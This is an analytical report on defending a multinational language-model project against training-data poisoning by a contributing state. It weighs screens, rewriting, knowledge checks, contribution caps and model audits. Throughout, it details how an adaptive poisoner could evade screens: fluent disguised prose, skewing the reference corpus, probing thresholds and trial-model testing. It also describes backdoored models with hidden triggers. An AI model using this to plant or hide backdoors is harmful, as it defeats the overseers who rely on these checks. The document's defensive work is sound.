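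The likely explanation is that the filters evaluate the whole page. The planted text averaged under 38 words, and no wording of a comment can turn a Spanish page into an English one or take a website off a blocklist. Natural comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, which also suggests that the comment itself had little effect. In one published example, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter with a score almost 300 times the cutoff, evidently because the page around it was good enough.

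Graf and colleagues point out that the filters work on whole documents, but they did not test this explanation directly. GPT-4.1's first attempts may also have been so fluent that revising them could not improve their results on the filters.

In either case, the result gives little reassurance about a contributing state, which controls the whole document. It can start with genuine articles that already pass the filters and add a short passage to each. Most of the altered articles should still pass, and the state can drop the others before delivery. The experiment also used filters built to remove junk, so it does not show how an attacker would fare against a screen designed to find poison.

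### What a state adds to a laboratory attacker

The attackers in these studies were small research teams, often working to a deadline. A state could employ native writers who know how a provincial court ruling or a local sports report should sound. In a language that few outsiders read, such writers may help more than any optimisation method. A state could also run its own language models, which would not refuse the work or leave records on an outside company's servers.

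The state could also train trial models. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, in about nine hours on four servers. The same servers could complete more than 900 runs like this in a year, enough to compare many versions of a planted message and keep those that pass the screens and change the model. The project can train trial models too, but unlike the state, it does not know which behaviour to look for.

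If the project collects text every year, a state might also send only clean text at first, see what the project rejects, and put poisoned text in a later delivery. A good record might lead the partners to check the state's text less closely.

Even so, a state may not know the joint model's final size, tokenizer or later training, whereas researchers usually test poison on the model they designed it for. Results from trial models with a billion parameters may not hold for a larger joint model, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked much better in larger models. If the campaign employs many writers, any of them could also reveal it.

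Some evidence suggests that later training removes natural-looking poison more easily. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison written as plain prose, without question-and-answer labels, made the model prefer the favoured company 18.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated this difference. Poison labelled as questions and answers, which is easier to spot, still had an effect of 2.2 points after fine-tuning.

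A two-point difference is small, and each result averages only three pairs of companies. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also found that shifted beliefs could survive post-training, although their poison was in chat format. Still, a state that disguises its text as ordinary prose cannot assume the effect will last.

### When the suspect helps define normal

Most screens look for text that differs from a reference corpus. This is circular when the contributing state wrote much of that corpus. Li and colleagues measured how much of FineWeb-2, a public multilingual dataset made from web crawls, comes from state media. The table shows some of their results. "Controlled" means the government controls the outlet's editorial line, which excludes independent public broadcasters.

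| Language | Pages in the dataset | Share from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

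A high share is not in itself a sign of manipulation, as the Norwegian figure shows. Some outlets are unclassified, and the shares combine outlets from every country, so they do not show how much any one government supplied. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, but Waight and colleagues found that most Chinese web documents matching official text were on other sites. The amount of text that governments wrote could therefore be considerably higher.

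The number of pages may matter more than the percentage. A state that contributed a million Uyghur documents would supply six times as many as the whole web dataset contains. If the project built its Uyghur reference corpus from everything it had, about 86% of the corpus would come from that state.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a screen that measures distance from the average. Suppose the average embedding of the state's documents lies a distance d from the average of everyone else's, and the state supplies a share w of the reference corpus. The combined average moves towards the state's text, leaving it a distance of

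(1 − w) × d

The distance hardly changes when w is 3%, but at 86% it falls to about a seventh of d, and independent Uyghur writing becomes the text that looks unusual. The state can achieve this without putting any poison in the reference corpus, as long as its normal output shares the style and subjects of the poison it sends later.

Experiments on the image classifier for ones and sevens show a similar effect. When the poison equalled 30% of the clean data, an attack that did not account for its influence on the filters raised the error by 1.1 percentage points. Koh and colleagues then had the attack account for how its poison moved the filters' averages, and the error rose by 7.5 points. An earlier attack, which relied on moving those averages, had raised it by 39 points. At 3% poison, accounting for this influence made little difference. A contributor that supplies a few percent of the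 reference text probably cannot distort a screen of this kind much, but one that supplies most of the text in a language can.

The project could keep the suspect contribution out of the reference corpus and use only web text collected before anyone proposed the project. That would stop a state from flooding the reference corpus with new material, but the state would still benefit from what its media had already published. The remaining corpus might also be small. Without the known state media pages, the Uyghur dataset has about 136,000 pages, and dividing them among news, religion, law and fiction leaves few examples of each.

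Recent web text may make a worse reference corpus than old text. Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, according to Li and colleagues. They attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to independent outlets blocking web crawlers much more than controlled ones did. State media are well under 1% of English pages, so this hardly affects an English reference corpus. The same trend would be more serious in a language with few other sources, but nobody has measured it there.

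### Keeping the screens secret

The project could try to hide the screens to deny the contributor the advantage of running them first. A threshold is the easiest part to hide, but hiding it would do little against poisoned text that scores like ordinary text.

A state could also find a perplexity threshold by delivering 1,000 harmless documents with perplexities spread evenly from 50 to 300 and seeing which ones the project rejects. If it knows the scoring model, one delivery would locate the threshold to within a point. The project could refuse to disclose what it rejected, but a state would reasonably want to know why part of its national literature was missing.

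Hiding the detectors themselves would be harder to justify. The partners have to agree on how the project treats their text, and a member could suspect that a secret detector was rejecting its views on a border as poison. Also, if the people who build and run the detector come from member states, at least one potential poisoner may know how it works. An independent body might solve this if every state trusted it.

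Koh and colleagues provide some evidence about which secrets are worth keeping. They created poison for one method of training the classifier and then had the defender use another. The attacks remained effective against four of the five filters, but the training-loss filter now greatly reduced the damage, because its scores depend on the trained model and the attacker had predicted the wrong one. The researchers advise an attacker to leave a larger safety margin.

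By analogy, secrecy should help most with screens that use a trained model, such as spectral signatures. The partners could agree on the method openly, then choose the trial model's design at random after all the text had arrived. Nobody would have to trust a secret rule, and no state could test its text against that exact model beforehand, though a state could still test against several similar ones.

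The partners could extend this to the screens themselves. Suppose they agree on 20 screens, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and draw five by lot after delivery. If the errors are independent, using all 20 would reject about 18% of the clean text, while using five would reject about 5%. If a state's poison can pass only 15 of the 20, there is an 81% chance that the draw includes at least one screen that catches it. That risk is a deterrent for a contributor with a reputation to lose. The random draw doesn't help against poison that passes all 20, and Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to pass every filter because an attacker might not know which one the defender would use.

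### Combining screens

The partners could instead apply several screens to every document. Each one removes some of the text that an attacker could use, and some ways of evading one screen make a document easier for another to catch. Repeating a strange passage lowers its perplexity but creates duplicates. Scattering a message across many topics defeats clustering, but it can put a computer command in a recipe, where a language-model judge might notice it. The clustered poison passed the singular-vector filter by creating a new main direction of variation, but a spectral signature check looks for examples that lie far along such a direction.

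In at least one case, adding a filter made a large difference. Koh and colleagues could have used 1% poison to raise the error on ones and sevens to 4%, but the attack had almost no effect when it also had to pass the filter that measures distance along one line.

However, a project with many screens may get most of its protection from only a few of them. On Enron, the basic distance filter was essential, two others each reduced the error by a few percentage points, and the nearest-neighbour and singular-vector filters contributed almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that beating one or two components was often enough to defeat a complicated defence against adversarial examples. A project should therefore measure what each screen adds when the attacker already has to pass the others.

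If the screens' errors are independent, five screens with 50% recall each would catch about 97% of the poison. That calculation does not apply to an adaptive poisoner. If the poison looks like clean text to every screen, five screens with a 1% false positive rate each would catch only about 5% of it, and the state could make up the loss by planting 13 extra documents for every 250 it needs.

Perplexity, duplicate, clustering and language-model checks together would probably stop anyone from planting the gibberish backdoor, and would make it harder to plant a strange command in bulk. Fluent, varied articles that support a government's position on a border could still pass every check.

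Having to pass every check may still weaken an attack. Qi and colleagues' evasive image backdoor was somewhat less effective than an ordinary one, but Xue and colleagues' fluent examples remained effective after five successive screens. Nobody has published an equivalent test for pretraining, in which an attacker has to pass a full set of screens and researchers then measure how much of the planted behaviour the model learns.

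## What screening is still good for

A state that writes fluent, varied poison and tests it in advance will probably get it past the screens described so far. But some harmful text in a contributed corpus will not have been prepared so carefully. A state may unknowingly pass on damaged files, spam or web pages that a stranger has poisoned, and duplicate searches and perplexity filters can remove much of this material.

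Screens also limit what a deliberate poisoner can do. Random characters, rare trigger strings and hundreds of near-copies are easy to detect, so a careful state has to avoid them and write more varied text. Hiding part of the pattern weakened the TrojanPuzzle attack, but avoiding rare strings may not weaken an attack, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better with an ordinary file path as its trigger.

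### An order for the screens

Before screening, the project should record which state sent each document and compute a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It could then proceed in four steps:

1. Search the whole contribution for exact and near duplicates, keep one copy of each document, and record how many copies there were.
2. Compute cheap scores for each remaining document, such as word counts and perplexity, and compare them with those of trusted text of the same language and type.
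3. Embed the documents and look for unusually similar groups, both within topics and across them.
4. Have a language model read what remains, looking for strange content such as a rule linking a company's name to a computer command.

This order puts the checks that need the least computing first, but it may not save much. If the first three steps remove 10% of the documents, the language model still has to read the other 90%. The better reason to start with duplicates is that copies of legitimate templates would otherwise fill many of the clusters. Recording the number of copies preserves evidence that removing them would hide.

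The project should keep flagged documents in quarantine, along with every score and every reviewer's decision. If the finished model later shows a planted behaviour, investigators can search this record and trace suspicious documents to the state that sent them.

The record also shows how often each state's text is flagged. A high rate justifies a closer look at a state's text, but it isn't enough to accuse the state of poisoning. Suppose the screens flag 1.3% of one state's 500 million documents and 1% of everyone else's. The extra 1.5 million flags could not be due to chance, but the state might have sent a lot of text in dialect or badly scanned archives.

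### Thresholds and review capacity

The project is limited separately by how much clean text it is willing to lose and how many documents people can read. Suppose it accepts losing 1% of a 500-million-document contribution, so the screens flag 5 million documents. If its reviewers have 1,000 hours in total and read one document a minute, they can read 60,000 documents, or 1.2% of those flagged. If they had to read every flagged document, the screens could flag only 0.012% of the contribution.

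It therefore makes sense to set the cutoffs by the acceptable loss, remove flagged documents automatically, and have people read a selection. Reviewers could spend half their time on the documents with the most suspicious scores and half on a random sample of the rest, since an adaptive poisoner will avoid extreme scores. If about 500 of the 5 million documents were poisoned, reviewers who read 30,000 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

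The screens share the 1% allowance for lost data, and a screen that catches poison the others miss deserves a larger share. Deleting everything a language-model judge flagged would use up the whole allowance, because Draganov and colleagues' uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of clean examples. The project could instead use the judge's verdicts only to choose documents for people to read.

### Planted test documents

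The project can measure recall by secretly adding harmless test documents and counting how many the screens catch. For example, a set of documents might link an invented phrase to an invented soup recipe. After the states deliver their corpora, a small team that does not run the screens would insert test documents into all of them and keep a list of the documents' hashes. The team must remove any that the screens miss before training begins, so that the model does not learn from them. The project can also show the test documents to the human reviewers to measure how often people recognise poison.

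The number of test documents limits what the project can conclude. If the screens catch 90 of 100, the true recall is probably between about 83% and 94%. If they catch all 100, the true recall could still be as low as 97%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99.9%, the screens would have to catch about 3,000 test documents without a miss.

These figures hold only if the screens catch or miss each document independently, which is unlikely when one person wrote all the documents to the same plan. Counting campaigns instead of documents is safer. If the screens stopped 30 out of 30 independently designed campaigns, the project could be 95% confident of stopping at least 90% of similar campaigns.

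The result still covers only attacks the testers thought of. Draganov and colleagues found that screens which caught every example with a conspicuous trigger caught at most 6% of their Phantom Transfer data. A project that tested only conspicuous triggers would have reported perfect recall.

Testers should have access to the screens and try to beat them, as a hostile state would. In a joint project, some testers may come from the states being tested and would learn which attacks the project has considered. Separate teams that do not share their designs would reduce this risk.

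### Rewriting the text

A project can also have a language model rewrite every document to try to destroy the poison without identifying it. Graf and colleagues tested this on web pages that had passed their quality filters. They inserted four kinds of poison into the pages, split the text into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows how often the poison survived in 257 to 310 documents of each kind.

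| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| random characters after a trigger | the trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| a question repeated word for word after a trigger | the exact repetition | 1.0% |
| a harmful answer after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| the same harmful answer | its content | 70.0% |
| a claim that one company is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

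A state would have to plant about 21,000 documents with garbled poison for 250 to get through with the poison intact, but only about 380 if the poison were a claim. Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against poison that depends on exact characters, but it offers little protection when the poison depends on meaning.

The result for triggers may not apply to more natural ones. The trigger in these tests was a meaningless string, which a paraphrasing model is much more likely to drop than a company's name or a familiar phrase.

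Rewriting also damages authentic text. *RePro* (2025), which describes a method for more faithful rewriting, reports how earlier methods rewrote a web page of five facts about the Gallipoli campaign. One added loosely related material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The method that Graf and colleagues followed also added content not in the original.

Some of the changes made in rewriting could be dangerous. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes an audit of 501 medical texts and their rewritten versions. A language model flagged possible errors, and people checked every apparent invention and confirmed that most were not in the source text. When the source contained little information, the rewriting model sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case it reversed the meaning of a prescribing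 guideline.

These errors do not necessarily make the resulting model less accurate overall. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rewritten text to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 23.4% to 26.6% on a truthfulness test and from 51.3% to 54.3% on general-knowledge tests. But that model also trained on original text. A project using rewriting as a defence would have to discard the originals, because any poison would still be in them.

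A more faithful rewriting method would add fewer invented facts, but it would probably also preserve more of the planted claims. Rewriting seems best suited to web pages of little individual value, in languages that the rewriting model handles well.

### Checking claims against trusted knowledge

Another approach is to check whether a text is true, whatever its style. The best-known test of this is a medical study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), harmful completions rose by 4.8% when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, reports that the most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models.

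Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. According to Artsi and colleagues, the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

This check screens a model's output, and the second figure would be far lower in a training corpus. At those rates, the check wrongly flags about 211 harmless passages for every 1,000 harmful ones tested. If half the test passages were harmful, its false positive rate was about 21%. A screen with that rate would flag more than 100 million clean documents in a contribution of 500 million. The project could reduce that number by checking only medical text and flagging only statements that directly contradict the graph.

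A knowledge check also needs a reference that the partners accept. They may agree on drug doses and the boiling points of chemicals, but not on who started a war or where a border runs. Most local facts, such as the name of a village's former mayor, will not be in any database.

An attacker could also try to corrupt the reference. Many medical knowledge graphs are built from published papers, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigates whether machine-written text could poison the graphs.

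### Limiting each contributor's share

The project could limit how much of the training data comes from any one state, or give that state's text less weight. This does little against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents. If the project kept a random fifth of a state's text, the state could plant 1,250 poisoned documents and expect 250 to remain.

The evidence on planted preferences is mixed. Phantom Transfer's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a limit should weaken it. But Graf and colleagues found that an openly stated preference for one company over another survived large cuts in the amount of poison. In their 1.3-billion-parameter models, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the training tokens reduced the shift in preference only from 19.0 to 18.7 percentage points. At 0.001%, the shift was still 11.2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning then reduced it to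 between 2.3 and 3.3 points, regardless of the initial share of poison. These averages cover only three pairs of companies, but they suggest that moderate limits would not stop this kind of influence.

A limit is more useful for preventing one state from dominating a language, where it could supply most of the text on a subject and much of the reference corpus. But the limit can also exclude a lot of text. The public web dataset that Li and colleagues examined has about 166,000 Uyghur pages. If those were the only other Uyghur text, limiting a state to 20% of the language would mean accepting only about 41,500 of its documents, even if it offered a million.

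Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to web pages where anyone can post. A joint project could apply different weights to different sources within a contribution, but the contributing state fills in the source information. Only the contributor's identity is reliable, so a limit per state is harder to evade than a limit per newspaper or website.

### Auditing the trained model

If poison gets through, the project may still be able to detect its effect on the model. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models they had poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan, and on others with a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

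The simplest audit worked best. It consisted of asking each model four questions, including what its favourite thing was and who it was loyal to, and having GPT-5 judge whether the answers were suspicious. The table shows how often GPT-5 found them suspicious.

| Model | Constant preference for Reagan | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
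| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions clearly exposed the constant preference, although the judge often failed to identify it, mentioning Reagan in at most 40% of cases for any model. Questions without the trigger were much less effective against the backdoor. Gemma-3 looked suspicious, but the judge never identified a backdoor in it or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The unpoisoned model's scores of 30% and 10% show how much the results can vary by chance.

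Two other audits did worse. One used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another scores the conversation. Under Petri's default instructions, the poisoned models averaged 6.2 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale of how much attention the behaviour needed, and the unpoisoned model averaged 6.4. In the other audit, the researchers wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. This exposed the constant preference in OLMo-2, but the result for Gemma-3 was less clear, and the method did not reliably reveal the backdoors.

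Finding a trigger is difficult even when the auditor knows what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, then searched for the triggers without using the training data. Two of their methods looked for strings that produced the planted behaviour, and found many that made the models comply with harmful requests, but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply a word disturbed the parts of the model responsible for refusing, found the trigger 42% of the time.

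Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor who does not know the attacker's aim cannot defend against a well-made backdoor, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that depend on a phrase, like answering in Spanish when told to. The partners in a joint project could at least guess some likely aims, such as a slanted answer about a particular treaty, and test for those in several languages.

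Unlike these auditors, the project also has the training text. It could test the model on each phrase from suspicious clusters, and there would be far fewer of these than all possible triggers.

### What official guidance recommends

The most relevant official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, so it does not discuss a model that rival states build together, but many of its recommendations would still apply.

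The sheet recommends deduplication, anomaly detection and filtering before training. The evidence supports these measures against careless attackers and accidents. The sheet's claim that anomaly detection can "isolate and eliminate poisoned inputs" is too strong, because fluent poisoned text need not be anomalous. Elsewhere the sheet is more cautious, calling the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and saying that prescribing exact methods is impractical.

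The sheet's advice on records suits a joint project. It recommends hashes, digital signatures and a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them. Such a ledger would stop a state from changing its text unnoticed after delivery or denying that it had sent a document. It would not show that the text was harmless, since a state can sign poisoned text. The certificates that the sheet suggests requiring from data suppliers would not show this either, though a false certificate would give the partners grounds for a penalty.

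The NSA sheet suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published later that year contradict this for simple backdoors, though extra clean data may still help against false claims.

For web crawls, the sheet recommends trusting information more when it appears on many sites. This makes poisoning harder for someone who controls only a few sites, but a government's text can spread across many, as Waight and colleagues found for China. In a joint project, agreement between the corpora of different states would be better evidence, because no single state writes them all. Even this check could fail if the other states had collected their text from the same websites.
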